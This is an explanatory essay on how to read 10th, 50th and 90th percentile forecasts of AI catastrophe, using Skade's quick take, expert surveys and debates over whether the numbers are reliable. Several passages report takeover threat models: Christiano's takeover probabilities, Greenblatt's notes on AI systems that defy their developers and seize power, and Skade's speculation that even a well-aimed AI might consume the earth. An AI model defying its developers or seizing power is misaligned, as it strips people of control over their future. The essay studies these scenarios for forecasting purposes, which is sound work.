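# Forecasting when an AI catastrophe might happen: 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, and how far to trust a quick guess

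## What a three-date forecast says

A three-date forecast gives the dates by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The more unsure the forecaster is about the timing, the further apart the dates are. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use the format, often shortened to 10/50/90, to forecast the arrival of powerful systems and disasters that such systems might cause. Some of these forecasts come from months of research and modelling, but many others are quick takes that people state publicly after little thought or research.

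Simon Skade, who has a background in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, published a quick take of this sort in about March 2025. It appeared in *Towards_Keeperhood's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the discussion site LessWrong. (A later post of his places it six months before the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, which took place on September 4 according to Google DeepMind (2025).) He warned at the start, "I did not carefully think about my predictions," and explained that he was posting them because he thinks it generally good to state things publicly. He summarized his view as "I don't know", then gave waiting times for three events. The calendar dates in the table are counted from March 2025.

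| Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun starts to "get eaten" | 3 years (March 2028) | 12 years (March 2037) | 37 years (March 2062) |
| An AI reaches a rating of 4000 on Codeforces | 9 months (December 2025) | 2.5 years (September 2027) | 11.5 years (September 2036) |
| An AI is better at mathematical research than the best human mathematician | 2 years (March 2027) | 7.5 years (September 2032) | 28 years (March 2053) |

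The first event is a serious one, because an AI that could begin to consume the sun for its own purposes would have power far beyond anything people could resist. Codeforces is a programming contest site where a contestant's rating rises with good results against strong opponents. For the third event, Skade required the world's best mathematicians to agree that the AI was better.

He also gave the dates as a conditional forecast, which holds only if its assumptions are true. He assumed that governance does not succeed in preventing basically all AI progress and that no huge global catastrophe happens in the meantime.

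### Reading the numbers

Each date in the table is a percentile (also called a quantile), the date by which the forecaster gives the event a stated probability of having happened. Skade's 10th percentile for the sun is March 2028, which means he gave the event a one in ten chance of having started by then. He was not predicting that it would start in 2028.

The 50th percentile is the median. If Skade means his numbers, he should be as willing to bet that the event will come before March 2037 as after it. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval, since it leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end. For the sun it covers 34 years, for mathematics 26, and for Codeforces just under 11.

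On a graph of probability against year, the line for the sun starts at zero in March 2025, climbs to 10% in 2028, and then rises more steeply to 50% in 2037. After that it flattens, taking another 25 years to reach 90% in 2062. Skade gave no point after 2062, and the line need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

This line is the cumulative curve. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines it as the curve that gives, for each possible value of an uncertain quantity, the probability that the quantity will be at or below that value. Here the quantity is the date of the catastrophe. The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2037 has also happened by 2038. The three dates fix three points on the curve, and anyone who wants the probability for another year has to fill in the curve between them.

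People often mistake the median for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. The steeper the curve is in a given year, the more likely the event is to happen that year. The curve for the sun rises by about 3.3 percentage points a year up to 2028, by 4.4 points a year between 2028 and 2037, and by only 1.6 points a year between 2037 and 2062. The event is therefore nearly three times as likely in a typical year of the nine before the median as in a typical year of the 25 after it. The most likely year is probably well before 2037, but three points are too few to identify it.

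The median is not the average either. Suppose that the probability spreads evenly within each stretch, so that the first 10% falls on average at 1.5 years, the next 40% at 7.5 years and the following 40% at 24.5 years. Put the last 10% at 37 years exactly, the earliest it could be. The average waiting time is then

0.1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 24.5 + 0.1 × 37 = 16.65 years,

or late 2041, more than four years after the median. If the last tenth of the probability belonged at 100 years instead of 37, the average would rise to almost 23 years and the median would stay where it was.

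Both differences arise because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but it can be late by almost any amount. All three of Skade's forecasts have this lopsided shape. The gap from the median to the 90th percentile is 2.8 times the gap from the 10th percentile to the median for the sun, 3.7 times for mathematics and 5.1 times for Codeforces. Shortening the sun forecast from "3, 12 and 37 years" to "12 years, give or take" drops two of its three dates and hides the lopsided shape.

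How far to trust such numbers depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. One forecast can't show calibration, because if the sun is untouched in 2062, Skade can point out that he gave that outcome a 10% chance. Testing it would take something like a hundred reasonably independent forecasts by the same person. If the person is well calibrated, about ten of the events should happen before their 10th percentile dates, about eighty within the 80% intervals, and about ten later or never. Skade's three forecasts all depend on how fast AI improves, so the events will tend to come all early or all late.

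Poor calibration is common. A well-known demonstration is *The Difficulty of Assessing Uncertainty* (1976), by the petroleum specialist E. C. Capen (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Capen put ten questions to more than 1,200 people at local meetings of petroleum engineers, including the length of the Amazon and the founding year of St. Augustine, Florida. He asked some groups for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answers, and other groups for ranges at lower levels, down to 30%. The groups missed about 68% of the questions on average, almost regardless of the level he requested. Well-calibrated people would have missed about that many with 30% ranges, but only 20% with 80% ranges. Giving ranges too narrow for what one knows is usually called overprecision. Anyone who writes down a 10th and a 90th percentile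 date for an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake, although quiz questions are very different from forecasts about AI.

### Where the format comes from

The practice of fixing a probability first and asking for the value that goes with it comes from decision analysis, which applies formal methods to difficult choices in business and government. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts and turned their judgments into probabilities. A 1972 conference version, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, sorts the questions by what the interviewer holds fixed. The interviewer can name a value and ask for the probability, with a question such as "How likely is it that next year's sales will be 3,000 units or fewer?" Or the interviewer can name a probability and ask for the value,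 with a question such as "What level of sales corresponds to a 10% probability?" If the quantity is a year instead of a sales figure, the second question gives the first date of a three-date forecast. The number of points the Stanford analysts collected depended on how much the quantity mattered to the decision.

Oil companies came closer to the modern format because they had to decide where to drill before they knew how much oil was there. Capen reports that his company had for several years asked its exploration staff for 10% and 90% points for the size of a find before drilling. A computer program then calculated the rest of the curve, including the 50% point, so that the geologist could check whether it all looked right. Capen admits that most geologists "just accept whatever comes out", and he guessed that their 80% ranges contained the true size about half the time.

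The oil industry has since formally adopted low, middle and high figures. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Classification System and Definitions* recommends a low, a best and a high estimate for most kinds of resource, and gives the median, or P50, as one possible measure of the best estimate. Oil engineers' percentile labels run in the opposite direction from those in a forecast of dates, where the 90th percentile is the late date. Under *Petroleum Reserves Definitions 1997*, an estimate of proved reserves needs at least a 90% probability that the quantity recovered will equal or exceed it, so P90 is the low, cautious figure.

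How the format reached AI is less clear. Most early polls of AI researchers didn't use it. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would be before computing showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference for the years by which they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to human-level machine intelligence. The median answer for the 50% year was 2050.

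The survey that made the format familiar followed in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report modelling their questions on those earlier AI questionnaires, and mention neither oil nor decision analysis. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. The question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and, for each of the three probabilities, to pick a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never".

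The overall medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Each is the middle answer among the people who gave a date, so the three together are not any one person's forecast. The averages were far later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183, because nobody could answer earlier than 2012 and a few people gave very late dates. The median and average differ in Skade's forecast for the same reason. The figures also exclude everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% date, 28 people did so, about one respondent in six, and counting them as later than any date would have made the 90% median later than 2075.

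The survey's respondents answered more than a decade ago, and the typical respondent's 10% date has passed. Müller and Bostrom stress that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of people in the field, and they did not present the dates as good predictions. Their invitation promised that the form would take only a few minutes, so the best-known early set of 10/50/90 dates for AI was largely a collection of quick takes.

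Later researchers kept the format partly because it is easy to analyse. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI would be able to do various shares of paid human work. They asked for the number of years at 10%, 50% and 90% probability, which let them fit a complete curve to each person's answers.

### A capability, a catastrophe and a probability

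Three dates are only as informative as the event they belong to, and in discussions of AI people often run three different things together.

One kind of date is when an AI will be able to do a particular thing. The surveys asked about this, and so do many careful forecasts. In 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, updated its forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The arrival of such a system would not necessarily harm anyone.

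The date of a catastrophe can differ from the date when AI reaches a given capability. A system with that capability causes a catastrophe only if somebody builds it, the system or its users do something disastrous, and nobody stops them in time. Each step can add delay, and any of them may never happen. A catastrophe could also come sooner, if people misuse a weaker system.

Müller and Bostrom asked separately about the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, which has no date in it. They asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to say how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. On average the respondents put 18% on "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", though the most cited authors put only 8% on it and the participants in the conferences on general intelligence 24%. If the chance of the capability by 2040 is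 50%, multiplying by 18% gives roughly a 9% chance that by 2040 the world will contain a machine intelligence that leads, sooner or later, to existential catastrophe. So although the capability has a median date, the catastrophe does not, because on these figures it is much more likely never to happen.

Skade's own forecast shows how easily the three are confused. His dates for Codeforces and mathematics concern capabilities. His dates for the sun are also closer to a capability forecast, though they sound like a forecast of doom. He had first written "earth", and changed it after a reader said that an AI might choose to leave the earth alone. He kept the same three dates, which suggests that they reflect how powerful AI becomes more than what it does to people. In the same exchange he called it plausible that even an AI with good aims would consume the earth, after recording the relevant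 information so that it could perhaps rebuild the planet later. His forecast is also conditional on no huge global catastrophe happening first, so it leaves out some of the disasters that a worried reader would most want dated. The reader who questioned "earth" had missed that condition until Skade pointed it out.

Elsewhere in the thread, Skade gave a probability of about 0.82 that "this branch of humanity won't fulfill the promise of the night sky", and a lower one that everyone dies. He gave no date for either outcome, so combining the 0.82 with the 12 years to report that he expects AI to ruin the human future by 2037 would attribute to him a forecast he never made.

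## Why people publish three dates

Skade posted his dates because he thought it was good to state things publicly, and the post gave him a record of his forecast. About seven months later he went back to it, decided that AI was improving faster than he had expected, and moved his dates earlier.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed his beliefs about AI in *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted them, and so that he would have one place to send people who ask what he thinks. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 18 years from 2027 to 2045 cover only the middle 50% of his probability, so they shouldn't be compared with Skade's 34-year interval for the sun, which covers 80%. For readers who find this "too probabilistic",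 Alexander also describes the course of events he considers most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median.

Other forecasters want to show uncertainty that a single year would hide. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord writes that if Kokotajlo said "4 years", almost everyone would hear something like "between 3 and 5 years". He adds that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has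 happened.

*AI 2027* has a single year in its title, although Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. One of the authors explained in the comments on Ord's essay that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Ord expects some people to call the forecast discredited once 2027 has passed.

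### Which date a decision needs

People also use the dates to plan. Ord once thought he had no time left to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He now gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord's decision depended on the chance that AI arrives before the book has its effect, which is neither his 10th percentile nor his median. Readers can estimate that chance from anyone's three dates. In Skade's forecast for the sun, five years is two years past the 10% date, and the chance rises by 4.4 percentage points a year, so it reaches about 19% by then.

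How much to save depends on both the early and late dates. A person may lose a job to AI at the early date, or may need to pay for decades of ordinary old age if the late date is right. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI creates an underclass lasting more than a generation, but he notes that it could still outlast a person's savings, so preparing for it may make sense.

Precautions need an earlier date than most other plans. Suppose a precaution wastes one unit of money for each year it is ready too early and costs nine units for each year it is ready too late. The best date to aim for is then the 10th percentile. Aiming slightly later than that would save one unit per year of delay with 90% probability and cost nine units per year of delay with 10% probability, so the expected saving equals the expected cost. If both mistakes cost the same, the best target is the median. In general,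 the right percentile is the cost of being a year early divided by the sum of the costs of being a year early and a year late.

Extinction doesn't fit this formula well, because the loss is the same whether the precaution is a month or ten years late. A planner should instead compare the money saved by waiting another year with the extra chance of disaster in that year, which depends on how steep the cumulative curve is.

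*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for governments, but without a formula. It is a review of AGI forecasting methods from RAND, an American policy research organization. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review recommends that policies on security and dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too soon. It also recommends supporting research and talent whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and starting is expensive. Under its recommendations, help for displaced workers can begin when job losses appear in the data, but governments need to start setting up the programs years earlier.

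### The argument for headlining the 10% date

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that the 10% date for AGI should replace the median as the headline figure and be the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he writes that humanity would do far more about a 10% chance of aliens landing this year than it is doing about AI. He put the 10% date in 2026 because the 80% range of a forecast he used began in 2027, which left a 10% chance that AGI would arrive earlier.

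Readers disputed both the probability and the event it referred to. Marcus Abramovitch doubted that either the chance of AGI in 2026 or the chance of doom given AGI was above 10%. If both are at most 10%, the chance of AGI in 2026 followed by doom is at most 1%. Another commenter, fergusq, pointed out that one of the forecasts Colbourn relied on, from the forecasting site Metaculus, defines "weak AGI" by four tests: a version of the Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None of these is dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do all four would be general enough to do AI research, and would then improve itself rapidly. Fergusq answered that someone could train one network on the four tasks. This objection is serious because Colbourn uses the date for a capability as the deadline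 for preventing a catastrophe.

His reasoning about precautions is sound, though. A treaty that is ready on the median date has a 50% chance of being too late. But 10% is not a special threshold. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, the formula above gives the 1% date, and if the loss is large enough, the deadline is today. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They also list drawbacks of precautions, such as research that nobody pursues and rules that favour large companies over startups.

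The 10% date also makes a poor headline, because about nine in ten such dates from a well-calibrated forecaster will pass without the event. Readers who take each date as a prediction will conclude that the forecaster keeps getting it wrong. It is safer to plan precautions around the 10% date and publish it with the other two.

### Whether a wide range should change what people work on

Ord's main claim is that most people should have "broad" timelines, spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much, he argues, that giving a narrow range amounts to assuming you see things more clearly than most of them. Many of them also have wide ranges themselves, including Kokotajlo, who is known for believing in short timelines. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

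Ord thinks this should affect what people do. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the world will look much as it does now. If it arrives in 2035, the US will be in the presidential term after next, other companies may lead the field, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. In that world, work tailored to today's politics would be worth less, while slow projects such as founding a research field, building an organization or training students would be worth more. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

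Uncertainty about the date is not a reason to relax. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake. He thinks governments and society at large do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while the people already working on AI risk may concentrate too much on that possibility.

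A commenter on the essay agreed that the range should be wide, but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. They put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argued that early scenarios are more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. Finally, they argued that work aimed at short timelines carries over well to long ones, more so than the reverse.

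How much this matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose that a project aimed at early AI is worth 1 if AI comes early and *r* if it comes late. A project aimed at late AI is worth 0 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. If the chance of early AI is *p*, the first project is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* on average and the second is worth 1 − *p*. With Ord's one in five chance for the next five years, the first project wins only if *r* is above 0.75, so it must keep more than three quarters of the value that a purpose-built project would have. With the commenter's 50%, it wins if anything carries over at all. (The two probabilities are for somewhat different events.)

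The sum also leaves out differences in what the research group Forethought calls "leverage", meaning how much good each project does if its own scenario comes true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it describes as a rough research note, recommends considering leverage together with the probability of each scenario. Ord argues that slow projects can grow for years, which would raise the value of the second project above 1. The disagreement is hard to settle because the commenter offered only a general impression of how well work carries over, and Ord's examples are projects that succeeded. But it shows why the whole range matters, since two people with the same median can have very different chances for the next five years, and should then choose different work.

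### Whether lay readers can follow three numbers

In the comments, one reader who liked the essay said that explaining a distribution to most friends would take "an hour and a large napkin". The reader had tried telling people that the date could well fall between 2030 and 2040, but they seemed to find this vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out a date before 2030 and think it will probably be before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American colleges report applicants' test scores in a similar way and school-leavers and their parents seem to understand them. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people even more than two.

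Nobody in the exchange had tested this on readers. Ord's sentence is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance. A version with numbers is hardly longer: "I think there's a one in ten chance it happens by 2028, and it's as likely as not by 2037." The 90th percentile date can follow for readers who want it.

### The case against giving numbers at all

Some critics think forecasters shouldn't expect anyone to act on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University discuss estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They see only three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to calculate from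 a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) tried to persuade one another. Even afterwards, a fairly high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one from the superforecasters.

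A track record normally helps people decide which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it can't do so for very unlikely events. In it, one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The difference matters for only one event in a hundred, and each time it worsens the second forecaster's result on a standard logarithmic score by about 0.01 points. The average gap is therefore about 0.0001 points per forecast, while luck typically moves the score by about 0.3. Telling the two apart would take something like a hundred million forecasts.

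This argument barely weakens the case for three-date forecasts, because about a hundred forecasts are enough to test probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. But none of those forecasts can be about AGI or an AI catastrophe until one has happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters who do well on short, well-defined questions may do badly on long, vague ones. They rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as "low" and that of the general shift toward earlier dates as "high". The "high" rating is for how consistent the signal is across methods, which doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are right.

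Readers may also give a published number more weight than it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to anchor on the tournament's published medians, so estimates could converge without new evidence. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, so a reader who treats his dates and theirs as two independent opinions is partly counting one opinion twice. The commenter who defended short timelines tries to limit this by usually stating probabilities close to what they would be without deferring to others. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can also change what happens, since optimistic ones attract money and talent that may speed up development.

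### What the defenders reply

Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines an expert who says a crewed Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely". That word could mean 5% or 25%, and space agencies might act differently on each. The expert has already made a judgment, and a percentage expresses it more clearly. Giving a percentage doesn't imply that the forecaster knows much. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can ask the forecaster.

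Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked at Metaculus, so she had a stake in the matter. She argues that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and that people interpret them very differently. Her example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the ten weeks before it, one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another outlet said there would be no invasion. Over the same period the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%. Readers could see opinion shifting in the numbers and check afterwards who had been closer. One well-chosen success about a war is weak evidence that forecasts about AI decades ahead are reliable, but Hickman also suggests tracking who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run.

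Alexander writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%, but this rule doesn't work for dates. Such a person would give a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and also by 2100. Together, those answers imply that the catastrophe can't happen between those years, which someone with zero knowledge has no reason to believe. A forecaster needs some beliefs about how fast things change to produce a cumulative curve, and should state them.

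Probabilities for unique events can be meaningful, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving them. They don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts, or ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they reject using the numbers to justify costly public policy. Much of their case against that use holds, since nobody has shown that they can date an AI catastrophe well. But a policy made without numbers still relies on guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is a forecast, and as Hickman observes, it invites the question "by how much?"

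They also ask forecasters to explain clearly their process and the evidence they considered, which is reasonable even for a quick take. Skade explained his process when he warned that he hadn't thought carefully, but he gave readers almost no basis for judging why the sun should have 12 years and not 30.

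## Defining the catastrophe and the conditions

A reader can't judge whether 12 years is a sensible median without knowing exactly what event the forecaster means, so a forecaster should define the event before choosing any dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much the definition matters. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about two sizes of disaster.

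Two events that could each be called "an AI catastrophe" have 10th percentile dates many decades apart in expert forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Even with rapid progress, that chance doesn't reach 10% until 2100.

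### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions that mix deaths with money can set a low bar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing such an outcome by late 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as usual. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts thought mainly about one type of harm. If some were estimating the chance of mass deaths and others the chance of financial losses,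 the average of their answers doesn't forecast either.

Other surveys ask about extinction together with outcomes nearly as bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Random groups received different wordings. Of those asked whether AI would cause this outcome, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked whether people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The gap is small and may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, but naming a cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine.

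Extinction would have a fairly clear date, but permanent disempowerment would not, because nobody could know at the time that it was permanent. A more exact definition doesn't necessarily help. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose participants forecast "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. No one alive today could confirm that a collapse had lasted that long. Even with this definition, the participants worried about AI gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical ones gave 0.12%.

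Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, separated several of these outcomes in *My views on “doom”* (2023) because people kept asking him for a single probability of disaster. He distinguishes dying from having a bad future. AI systems could take over and govern the world without killing everyone, and he thinks this might not be terrible, although humanity would have given up control of its destiny. He also distinguishes being killed by AI from dying soon after it arrives, for example in a war fought with weapons that AI helped to invent. His estimates overlap enough that another post, *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, diagrams them.

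| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in any way | 46% |

The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. Except for takeover, the outcomes in the table count only if they happen within ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. To turn that limit into a calendar date, a reader would also need to know when Christiano expects such AI.

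The date of an AI takeover may be very different from the date of human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems that defy their developers seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and extinction would be about 25% likely. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes". He counts it as extinction if the takeover leaves everyone dead within 300 years, so a takeover in 2040 could lead to extinction as late as 2340.

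Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because he estimates that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. He puts the chance that the AI would have such a wish at perhaps 85%. A commenter accepted the reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Two people could therefore agree on every date for a takeover and still disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

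A forecaster may also have an early date for one event but not for another. Another commenter, who mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates, gives takeover about a 35% chance within ten years, so the 10th percentile for takeover is less than ten years away. But if a takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction, the chance of a takeover within ten years that does so is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, just short of the 10th percentile.

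The most practical event for a quick forecast is one that people could recognize when it happened. "AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years" fits fairly well, although people might still argue about the cause. A forecaster who is more worried about losing control of AI can give separate dates for an AI takeover.

### How Skade's event changed

Skade's explanation for changing "earth" to "sun" makes it odd that he kept the same dates. He had originally chosen the earth because an AI could probably consume it quickly, whereas he didn't know how long the sun would take. The words "starts to" reduce the problem, since an AI could start on the sun long before finishing it. But an AI might still take longer to reach the sun than to start on the earth, where it would already be, and Skade did not say why the two delays should be equal.

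The change also made the event less clearly a catastrophe. If an AI with good aims spared the earth and used the sun instead, as the objecting reader had suggested, the new dates would include futures in which people are safe.

Skade changed the event again in *I updated my timelines*, posted in about October 2025. He now gave 1, 3.3 and 18 years for "dyson sphere level capability". A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its energy. His median moved from March 2037 to early 2029. He attributed this to faster AI progress, but the new event could explain part of the change, since an AI may be able to build a Dyson sphere years before it starts building one, if it ever does.

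Skade also changed the assumptions. The first forecast assumed that governance would not stop basically all AI progress, while the second assumed no coordinated slowdown. Ruling out slowdowns as well as complete halts should make the dates earlier, even if his view of AI had stayed the same. To show how much his view of AI had changed, he would have needed to give new dates for the old event under the old assumptions.

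### What the conditions leave out

Skade said he didn't particularly expect the outcomes that his conditions ruled out, but he gave no probability for them. If there is an 80% chance that his conditions hold, and AI never consumes the sun when they fail, every probability in his forecast shrinks by a fifth. The chance by March 2028 falls from 10% to 8%, the chance by March 2037 from 50% to 40%, and the chance by March 2062 from 90% to 72%.

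If we fill in the curve with straight lines, the 10th percentile moves by only about half a year, to late 2028, while the median moves by almost eight years, to about the start of 2045. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because the curve never rises above 80%. The calculation is rough because it ignores that a halt agreed in 2050 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2030. If we accounted for this, the 10th percentile would move even less.

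The probability of a catastrophe depends partly on the chance that something else prevents it. A ban on advanced AI could do so, although it would only postpone a catastrophe if governments later lifted it. A nuclear war could destroy the industry that makes AI chips. AI that reliably does what people intend could remove the danger if it came first and helped to stop dangerous systems. A forecaster who thinks only about how a catastrophe might unfold will tend to forget these possibilities and overestimate its probability.

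In a rough forecast from about 2022, Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, gave AI about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and divided the other half among three ways of avoiding one. He gave 10% to alignment turning out not to be very hard, 20% to people solving it mostly through difficult technical work, and 20% to similar work with strong help from governance, which would slow AI down and allow more time to study it. Assuming that this help never comes rules out the last 20% and raises the risk to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, even though Lifland's opinion of AI hasn't changed.

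Christiano made a similar comparison in the comments on his post. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over, given the prevention efforts he expects, and about 50% if nobody tries to prevent it. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products controllable. The gap still matters to anyone deciding whether to work on the problem, because it is an estimate of how much prevention can achieve. Quoting the 50% without its condition would ignore the effect of that work.

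Even one extra word can introduce a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that reused Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or disempowerment but added "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. The extra word can't explain all of this difference, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

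To combine forecasts for different scenarios, you weight each one by how likely its scenario is. The panel's experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Someone who considers rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely, ignoring everything in between, gets 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%.

### Why some percentiles don't exist

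Many forecasters think an AI catastrophe will probably never happen. Their cumulative curves are incomplete distributions, which level off below 100%. Let *p* be the probability that the event ever happens, and let *G*(*t*) be the probability that it has happened by date *t*, given that it happens at some point. The probability that it has happened by date *t* is then

*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*).

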